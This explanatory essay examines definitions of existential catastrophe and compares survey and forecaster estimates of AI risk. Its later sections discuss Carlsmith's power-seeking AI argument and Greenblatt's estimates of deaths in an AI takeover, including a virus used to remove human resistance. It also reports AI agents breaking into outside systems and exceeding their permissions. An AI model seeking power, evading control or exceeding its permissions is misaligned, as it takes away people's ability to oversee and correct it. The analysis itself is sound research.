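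Imaging does count any harm that the discovery causes. If the resistance would have had a real chance but gives up when it hears the news, the discovery has made the future worse, and the expected value falls for the same reason as after any other damaging event.

Readers raised much of this when they discussed Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper online. One objected that if people went from thinking a comet strike unlikely to being almost certain of it, the change in their knowledge would itself count as a catastrophe. Another concluded that one should keep expected value high by not investigating existential risks. Greaves thinks that even the conditioning version wouldn't lead to bad policy, because plausibly nobody can make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. People who refuse to investigate the regime avoid learning that it is permanent, but they also give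 up the chance of learning that it is weak. She still prefers imaging, though she presents this as her own sense of what we should want to say.

Evidential probabilities create another difficulty when the catastrophe is already known. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. In 2023, supposing that the takeover happened doesn't change the expected value, so the formula shows no loss. Greaves suggests using the probabilities that applied before the takeover. She adds that philosophers of science face a similar puzzle about how already known facts can support a new theory, and she expects a solution to either problem to apply to the other.

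The same thing can happen with a catastrophe that people strongly expect. Greaves notes that an almost certain event hardly changes expected value when it occurs. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that AI will take over and leave a future worth 2.98, with a 1% chance of a future worth 100. The expected value of the future is then about 3.95, and the takeover would reduce it by about a quarter. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe. It would count as one only if the loss were measured from a time when the outcome was still open, so a model using this definition needs a stated starting date.

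### Objective chances

Cotton-Barratt and Ord specified objective probabilities, meaning chances that depend on how the world is and not on what anyone knows about it, so that discoveries would not count as catastrophes. Greaves works out a definition using these chances, under which an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if the expected value calculated from them falls by a large enough fraction. In the secret lock-in, the chance of recovery falls when the AI-supported regime takes over, and the discovery doesn't lower it further. The definition also handles the takeover of 2010, because the chances fell in 2010 whether or not people later got used to it.

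It is hard to say what these chances are. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has always had a physical chance of 1. The expected value would then never change, and no event would count as a catastrophe. Greaves therefore appeals to the chances we use when describing the world at a larger scale. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even if physics determines the result. Similarly, the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis seems, in some sense, to have really been what President Kennedy estimated, "somewhere between one out of three and even".

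But chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels, and the probabilities may differ between levels. Perhaps one level is the right one, or perhaps an event can be an existential catastrophe at one level but not at another. In the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, one of them suggested using something like an average of the probabilities that many hypothetical observers would give, or simply the view of an outsider who is well but not perfectly informed. A reader replied that he couldn't see how averaging subjective opinions would produce anything objective.

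Greaves finds it unclear which approach is better but leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid the question of levels. Evidential probabilities also suit models of AI risk, because the inputs to these models are estimates that people make from limited evidence. In the secret lock-in example, the chance that the regime is permanent is close to 100%, but a careful modeller outside the inner circle could only enter about 10%, the probability that the evidence supports.

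### The condition of permanence

The formula does not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves tests this with a case she admits is unrealistic. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people, more than could be expected to live after 2200, and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as the loss from extinction, so the episode counts as an existential catastrophe under the formula.

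Greaves would add a condition of permanence to exclude the sadist case, as Bostrom's wording already does. The reason is practical, since the dangers people actually worry about would all make the whole future worse. The victims' loss is permanent in one sense, because it will always be true that they suffered. Greaves therefore needs the condition to mean that, at every later date, the future from that date onwards is worth much less than it would have been, which isn't true after 2200.

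Someone who gives great weight to suffering may object that the narrower definition excludes an event as bad as extinction just because the event was short. Narrowing a definition directs attention to the cases that matter most in practice, but Greaves accepts that it also makes the definition more complicated and less widely applicable. The objector can keep the formula and leave out the condition that excludes such events.

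Requiring the loss to be permanent might also exclude some extinctions. In a comment on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo supposes that an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago kills every human. He estimates only about a 0.05% chance that no other intelligent, sentient species would evolve in the following billion years, and he expects the new species to be roughly as good as humans, so he would regard the loss as temporary. His estimate assumes an average wait of 132 million years, twice the time since that impact, but a single evolutionary history is very little evidence for such a precise number. Grilo makes an exception for a malevolent AI, because it would probably keep control of the future and leave no room for a successor.

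His example also shows that the benchmark is ambiguous. If "immediate extinction" means only that humans die out, the benchmark includes any value that a later species would create. The asteroid then qualifies as an existential catastrophe because it does exactly what the benchmark describes. If the benchmark means the end of all intelligent, sentient life from Earth, including any that would evolve later, Grilo's asteroid causes very little loss by comparison. The second reading fits better with Greaves's broad sense of "humanity".

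Permanence also has to be defined in terms of probability. If it meant that recovery never happens, nobody could tell at the time whether a takeover counted as an existential catastrophe, and expected value was attractive partly because it avoids that uncertainty. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines lock-in as entering, or being drawn towards, a state that civilisation is "extremely unlikely to ever leave", which would include a regime with a 1% chance of collapse. By contrast, *shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes existential catastrophes as events that "rule out the chance of a subsequent recovery", which, read strictly, would exclude such a regime.

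Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She measures this fraction using immediate, painless extinction as the baseline, and works out what the event brings about by imaging on evidential probabilities.

### Whether potential amounts to expected value

Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Greaves rules out two other meanings of "potential" and concludes that it amounts to expected value.

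Humanity's potential might be defined as the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves's counterexample is a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which the chance of escape is around 1%. It is much like Cotton-Barratt and Ord's regime with a slight chance of escape. With the figures used earlier, the best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so under this definition humanity's potential would be intact even though 97% of the expected value had been lost.

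Greaves also doubts that anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in theory reassemble humanity. Counting only realistic possibilities brings probabilities back in, because a possibility is realistic only if it is likely enough. It is then natural to weight the value of every future by its probability, which gives expected value. If the dictatorship does fall, we can use the same approach to describe an existential catastrophe followed by an equally large gain.

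Potential could instead be defined as the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this definition on the grounds that many of the scenarios people fear are catastrophes precisely because humanity would not act well in them. In a permanent dictatorship, for example, the best course of action would include the dictators giving up power, so by this definition the dictatorship would barely reduce humanity's potential.

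This argument works better for a human seizure of power than for an AI takeover. If AI systems have taken control and humans can't get it back, even perfect human behaviour will achieve little, so potential in this sense has collapsed. (That changes if the AI systems are moral agents and "humanity" includes them, as Ord allows.) A defender of this reading could treat human dictators similarly, by asking only what people outside the regime could achieve. Greaves's objection therefore doesn't completely defeat the reading, but anyone who adopts it has to say whose good behaviour to assume in each scenario.

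What humanity could achieve also differs from what it probably will achieve. A gifted pupil whom everybody expects to drop out has great potential but poor prospects. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 1,000, but our prospects are worth only 100 because we will probably fall far short. A peaceful, permanent stagnation worth 100 would then not reduce expected value, although it would put nine-tenths of the best future's value out of reach. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed that Bostrom's wording sets the most optimistic future we could reach as the standard, so merely failing to achieve an enormous improvement is a catastrophe. Greaves's equivalence is therefore more convincing as advice about what writers should mean by "potential" than as an account of what they have meant.

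The difference affects how to classify Cremer and Kemp's scenario of a billion peaceful years without major technological progress. On the expected-value definition, this future is a catastrophe only if the expected value of the future was previously much higher, and a small chance of something vastly better can be enough to make it so. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity settles the galaxy, which is worth 9,200, and a 99% chance that it stays on Earth, which is worth 8. The expected value is just under 100. An event that rules out settling the galaxy reduces it to 8, a loss of 92%, which qualifies as a catastrophe at either threshold.

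A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper doubted that losing such a small chance should be called a catastrophe. The reply was that this seems to be the kind of case Bostrom has in mind, and that the concept should include getting stuck on a course that stops further progress, even if billions of people go on to live good lives. Under the definition based on value actually lost, the same event would not be a catastrophe in 99 cases out of 100, because humanity would have stayed on Earth anyway and so has lost nothing.

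## How surveys and reports on AI define the catastrophe

Surveys and government reports on AI use much shorter definitions than Greaves's formula, because survey respondents have only a minute or two to give a number and officials need wording that a lawyer can apply. These definitions cover different events, and the differences are large enough to change a published probability severalfold.

### What each definition covers

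The best-known wording comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers from the 2023 round, the largest so far.

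Two respondents who expect the same future could give different numbers, because "similarly" leaves them to judge whether a comfortable but powerless existence would be nearly as bad as extinction. A human dictatorship is also a doubtful case, because the human species includes the dictator and so keeps power even if almost all its members lose it. The question doesn't restrict the cause, so a pathogen that terrorists designed with AI would count if it killed everyone.

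The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, uses numerical thresholds. Its tournament from June to October 2022, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its current panel uses a similar threshold of more than 10% of the world's population, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

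Anyone can check whether thresholds like these have been met, but the thresholds don't measure the loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed one person in five would pass the 10% threshold even if humanity later recovered, while a permanent AI takeover that kept everyone alive would not.

Other definitions concern control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed meaning of "loss of control" and proposed three degrees of it. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is "maximally severe and permanent", and their summary equates it with human extinction. They leave out disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", so the scheme has no clear place for a world in which machines govern healthy humans forever. That outcome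 isn't bounded, because it can't be contained, and it doesn't fit the summary's account of strict loss of control, because humans survive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a synthesis of research with a secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute. Stix and colleagues explain that its previous edition defined loss of control as a situation in which humans have no clear path to regaining control. That includes disempowerment even if nobody dies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily require the loss to be irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, because a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers can qualify. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face might well meet that description.

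The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. A permanent world tyranny could be a global catastrophic risk under this law but not an existential one, although Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would all call it existential.

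| Definition | Disempowerment without mass death | Dystopia | Harm by people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' main question | Yes, if as permanent and severe as extinction | Yes if machines rule, unclear if people do | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's death thresholds | No | No, unless enough people die | Yes, if AI counts as the cause |
| "Strict" loss of control (Stix and colleagues) | Out of scope | No | No, only misaligned or malfunctioning systems |
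| Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report | Yes | Only if AI systems bring it about | No, misuse is a separate category |
| US Act of 2022 | No | No | Yes |

### Three versions of one survey question

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked three groups of respondents different versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or disempowerment from AI. The version with no deadline had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The version limited to the next 100 years had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. The third version, which was about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems, had a median of 10%.

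These answers can't all be right. Any catastrophe that results from an inability to control AI also results from advances in AI, so the last version describes a special case of the first and cannot be more likely. No individual was inconsistent, because nobody answered both versions. The most likely explanation is that people find a catastrophe easier to imagine, and so judge it more probable, when the question describes how it would happen.

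Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better than humans, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quotes their finding that 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 41.2% to 51.4% for the versions of the question that mentioned disempowerment.

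In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts treats the similarity of the answers as a strength. Everyone who completed the survey answered two of these four questions, and three of the four had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the typical respondent doesn't consider the danger negligible, but it doesn't show how much of the 5% is for extinction, because none of the questions is about extinction alone.

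AI Impacts published its next survey round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, more than 18 months after the fieldwork in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes the design in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

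The median answer to the general question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, which 1,489 people answered in total, the mean was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median can exaggerate a small shift in opinion because survey respondents like round numbers. Few people who think the risk is between 5% and 10% will write down 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as about half of respondents answer 10% or more. Opinion seems to have moved towards greater concern, but these two rounds don't show that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

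The sample also has limits. Researchers who find the subject absorbing may be more likely to reply, but so may those who are tired of hearing about it. AI Impacts thinks the leading companies are probably under-represented, because their staff now publish less at these venues. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those optimistic about the field's potential.

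Wording had an even larger effect on the survey's dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, although one might expect a machine that can do every task to be able to do every job. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

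Respondents were more concerned about people misusing AI over the next thirty years than about AI systems with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information. Around 70% said the same about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and about authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, while 46% said it about powerful AI systems with badly set goals. Answers to the catastrophe question combine all these causes in one number, so that number can't be read as the probability of an AI takeover.

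### Lowering the threshold or extending the deadline

The effect of a threshold is clearer in the Institute's 2022 tournament, because the same people estimated the chances of two different events. The participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and experts in fields related to existential risk. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%. Choosing "catastrophe" over "extinction" therefore multiplies the reported risk by four for the AI experts and by more than five for the superforecasters.

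In spring 2026 the Institute asked its expert panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the Institute, which sets its threshold at about 800 million deaths. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, an amount that one severe hurricane can cause. In the study it reports, 272 specialists judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual.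 This result seems far more alarming than the Institute's for the same few years, but the two are compatible because their thresholds differ so much.

The Institute's later study, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which either the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least three years. According to the Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

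The participants spent weeks working through each other's arguments, but the gap remained. It became much smaller when the Institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a large fall in human well-being or population. Many sceptics apparently expected AI to go badly wrong eventually, and mainly doubted that it would kill or ruin everyone within the century.

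Under Bostrom's or Ord's broad definitions, a miserable but populated future that begins in 2400 could be an existential catastrophe, and a sceptic's answer of 0.12% would give almost no information about how likely that is. The Institute lengthened the period and widened the set of outcomes at the same time, so the study can't show how much each change contributed to the convergence. Forecasts about the next thousand years also rest on very little evidence, so agreement between the groups may partly reflect shared ignorance.

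### Personal estimates

Paul Christiano's April 2023 post *My views on “doom”* showed how much one person's p(doom) depends on which event counts as doom. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way within those ten years.

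The 20% consisted of 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. To reach the largest figure, he added the 9% to the 22% for takeover and then another 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments:

22% + 9% + 15% = 46%.

About a third of his total therefore involved neither a takeover nor mass death. He also expected many takeovers to leave most people alive.

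Lists of estimates tend to omit these distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that definitions of doom vary, but it includes Christiano's 46% in a list that it introduces with a survey estimate of extinction risk. Readers could mistake this figure for his probability of extinction, but it is more than double the probability he gave for most humans dying, which is a less severe outcome than extinction.

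The estimates that appeared in September 2026 also refer to different things. Hubinger estimated more than 10% for the next decade, which Financial Express stresses is his personal view and not an official Anthropic forecast. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time period. The same essay cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

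| Person | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2023) | 22% | AI takeover | No deadline |
| Christiano (2023) | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Christiano (2023) | 46% | Humanity's future irreversibly damaged | Within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Hubinger (2026) | More than 10% | All humans die | Next decade |
| Irving (2026) | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
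| Williams (2026) | 70% | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a slowdown |

Irving's 50% and Hubinger's 10% aren't directly comparable. If Irving was thinking of the next two centuries, he might expect less danger in the next ten years than Hubinger does. Williams's figure depends on a condition, and if he thinks that condition is unlikely to hold, his overall estimate could be much lower.

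The L.A. Times article correctly reported that Hubinger meant the next decade, but the summary at the top gave more than a 10% chance "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to three or four. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the debate, did write of "the end of the decade", but gave no probability.

Hubinger's figure also means something quite different from the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey, whose question has no deadline and includes disempowerment. The Institute's panel is a better comparison. Killing everyone includes killing 10% of the population, which is the event the panel forecast, so Hubinger must give that event a probability above 10% by 2036. The panel's median expert gave it 2% by 2050. Differences in wording don't explain this disagreement, which is at least fivefold.

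Selection probably explains some of it. Irving's estimate comes from interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with current and former employees of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, a Czech report on the interviews, says that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative because it includes too many safety team members. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who was also interviewed, gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that absurdly high.

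*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted AI Impacts' question. Even before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. Respondents had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and the organisers had added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", so both the sample and the wording could have raised the answers.

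Christiano spoke out again in September 2026, warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and adding that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He gave no number. As in 2023, he treated losing control and mass death as separate events.

### Whether such figures are unscientific

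Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that percentages of this kind are "absolutely unscientific" (Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*). Weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts to see how often it rained when they gave a 30% chance. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because it has never happened and no one would be left to check the forecast if it did. Experience training neural networks also doesn't obviously make a researcher better at predicting wars, pandemics or politics.

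Some critics say the framing of the 2023 survey promotes a preoccupation with speculative dangers at the expense of present ones, such as discrimination and lost privacy, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some also suspect commercial motives, since a frightening product can look powerful to investors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

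Agreement between estimates may be only weak evidence that they are accurate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers surveyed in 2023. Kauk doesn't regard the models' answers as independent judgements, because the models probably learned partly from published surveys. Almost a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Experts read published estimates too, so a new expert's estimate of about 10% may partly repeat earlier ones.

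People usually defend subjective estimates of the probability of doom by saying that decisions can't wait for a better method. *The AI Risk Spectrum* grants that no objective probability is available, but argues that subjective estimates still help people set priorities. Abbass told AFP that the situation is "still controllable" and that governments should regulate. These are judgements about how likely various outcomes are, though he gives no numbers. With numbers, readers can at least see how far two people disagree, and notice when someone gives a narrow event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it.

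This defence works if the figures are evidential probabilities in Greaves's sense, but it doesn't make them accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute scores its panel on questions that resolve within a few years, which should eventually show who forecasts better in the short run. But there is little evidence that skill at such questions carries over to technical subjects or to events decades away. Until there is, a difference between 5% and 10% probably means very little. The much larger difference in the 2024 study, between 0.12% and 20%, reflects a real disagreement about how the world works.

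Comparing the same forecasters' estimates under different assumptions may be more useful than the absolute numbers. When the Institute told its 2026 panel to assume rapid progress in AI, optimists and pessimists both roughly doubled their estimates, Insider.gr reports. Both groups also agreed that slower progress would considerably lower the risk, because society would have time to adapt. A government could consider that agreement without deciding whether 0.1% or 10% is the right baseline.

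## From AI takeover to existential catastrophe

A single figure such as Irving's 50% combines the danger of people losing control of AI with the danger of what the AI systems would do afterwards. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) separates the two. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the claim that AI will take power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

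Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system with faulty goals has a reason to gain and keep it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

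| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
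| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises exactly. He doesn't pretend that the figure is stable. Entering low and then high values for the premises moved the total from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also worried that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that adding premises pushes the total down. When he rewrote the argument with three premises he again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

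In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he reconsidered.

Carlsmith's first two premises look much more likely to be true today than they did then. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list forecasts ranging from 2027 to 2047 for the arrival of AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026. Developers already build agents that plan and act over many steps, so the incentives are hardly in doubt either. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other four figures gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or just under 10%.

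The other estimates could also change. When Carlsmith gave 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, he took into account that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If capable systems arrive earlier, there will be less time. In 2026, some AI agents broke into outside systems or exceeded their permissions. These incidents show that capable systems can act in ways nobody authorised, but they don't show that such systems want lasting power or could keep it if humans resisted.

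Carlsmith's first five premises describe a takeover, and the probabilities he gives them multiply to about 5.4%. Adding the last premise, that the takeover would be an existential catastrophe, lowers this only to 5.1%, so in his estimate almost every takeover would be one. He admits that he hadn't thought about that premise very much.

### Takeover, extinction and loss of value

Following Ord, Carlsmith understands an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the courses along which civilisation "could realistically develop". After a takeover, the AI systems could still give humanity a wonderful future if they wanted to. Carlsmith doesn't count this as a realistic possibility, just as nobody would expect him to jump out of a window merely because he is free to.

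After a takeover, human extinction and the loss of the future's value can come apart in either direction.

| After the takeover, AI systems ... | Do humans die out? | Is most of the future's value lost? |
|---|---|---|
| kill everyone and fill space with something worthless | Yes | Yes |
| keep people alive on Earth and fill the rest of space with something worthless | No | Yes, if most of the value lay beyond Earth |
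| kill everyone and build a flourishing civilisation of their own | Yes | Perhaps not, if their flourishing counts |
| govern well, so that people and machines both flourish | No | No, unless human control is itself a large part of the value |

Carlsmith's last premise is true in the first case and usually in the second. The other two cases are possible exceptions. He gives the premise a 95% probability, which amounts to judging that these two cases are together very unlikely or would be catastrophes anyway.

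### How many people would die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He excludes cases in which the systems buy that power from humans through deals the systems mostly honour. In the remaining cases, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

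He defines death broadly enough to include people whom the AI changes beyond recognition without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. But he counts humanity as extinct only if the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years.

Greenblatt thinks that everyone would die if the AI systems had all the power and no motive to keep people alive. The cause would probably be industrial expansion. Even without any hostility to people, machines expanding as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for its material. *But why would the AI kill us?* defends the same conclusion about an AI that is truly indifferent to sentient life. However, Greenblatt doubts that the AI would be completely indifferent.

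Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month and would probably use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even slight concern for humans might therefore be enough for them to spare us. He considers such concern about 85% likely. The AI systems could retain it from training, or other powerful beings, such as aliens they meet later, could offer them something in return for preserving us.

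He then allows a 20% chance that slight concern would fail to save people. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a lot. Several AI systems might be racing one another, so that none could risk slowing down. The AI might also never get round to such a tiny priority, as often happens in human organisations. This leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough to save people.

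Some AI systems might care more strongly about people or have no wish to expand quickly. After adjusting for this, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everybody at 15%. He adds about 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people or remake them, and about 5% for extinction during the takeover itself. The total is roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

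0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Readers disputed nearly every step in the online discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. A shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of her pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around might still prefer one more galaxy to keeping them, even if a galaxy was only a billionth of what it owned.

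Greenblatt replied that he means the kind of concern that would still lead an AI to give up a small share of its resources, however rich it becomes. He thinks people have this kind of concern, since even fairly committed utilitarians wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critic answered that this is a human quirk and a poor guide to a superintelligence. Nobody has evidence about the preferences of such a system, and the estimate of extinction risk is very sensitive to them. A commenter who accepted the basic argument gave only a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little, which would make extinction the likely outcome.

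Other readers expected the killing to come earlier, because an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems, and a designed virus would remove all these dangers at once. Human coups are often nearly bloodless, but people who seize a state usually want somebody to govern, which an AI might not. Greenblatt thinks that a slower takeover, which would be less deadly, might serve an AI better, because an attempt at mass murder would provoke the strongest possible response before the AI's control was complete.

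Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do. He expects the survivors to be powerless and the long-run future to be much worse whether a takeover kills a quarter of humanity or nearly all of it. His estimate can be combined with Carlsmith's, although their definitions don't match exactly. If 95 of every 100 takeovers are existential catastrophes and 25 of those 95 involve extinction, some humans survive in the other 70, and an analyst who counted only extinctions would miss nearly three-quarters of the catastrophes.

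### Whether AI successors could make up the loss

The 70 catastrophes with survivors count as catastrophes only if the AI systems do little of value with what they have taken. Someone who is optimistic about what the systems would do can reject Carlsmith's last premise. Ord would extend "humanity" to new kinds of moral agents, and Greaves has allowed that even machines without feelings might create vast numbers of beings whose lives go well.

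Carlsmith describes several possible reasons for optimism about a future after an AI takeover. Sufficiently intelligent minds may tend to converge on the same goals, either because those goals are right or because cooperation benefits them. The AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their lives or get what they want. Their alignment might also have failed only in part, leaving them with many of the values their developers intended.

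Biological humans may also be an inefficient way to produce value. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes calculated that the matter needed to sustain one person for one second could instead perform about 10³⁹ computing operations, and took this as a reason to expect that a misaligned AI wouldn't keep us in physical form. Another reader thought that, by the same reasoning, he might on reflection prefer a universe without biological humans, and he suspected that many other people would too. If careful human reflection does lead to that preference, the disappearance of our species would not be enough to show that the future has lost its value.

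Carlsmith gives little weight to the idea that more intelligent AIs would converge on what is right. If you program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't cause it to start trying to win or to reduce poverty. He credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the qualification that even if any goal can in principle go with any level of intelligence, some goals could tend strongly to go with high intelligence in practice. Carlsmith finds the argument from cooperation harder to assess, but notes that intelligent, strategic humans have committed plenty of atrocities. An AI far more powerful than we are would also need our cooperation less.

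A future populated by conscious machines wouldn't necessarily be good either, because such machines can suffer. A galaxy of sentient workers designed without regard for their welfare could be far worse than an empty one. Carlsmith adds that we hardly know how to identify which artificial systems deserve moral concern, so we can't reliably predict whether their lives would be worth living.

The strongest reason to doubt that the future would go well after an AI takeover is that, by assumption, developers failed to give the AI systems the goals they intended. Nobody selected the resulting goals for their value. The goals might still be good, and partial alignment makes this more likely than it would be for a goal drawn at random, but anyone claiming that the future would go well needs to explain why they would be. The arguments for optimism show only that a good outcome is possible.

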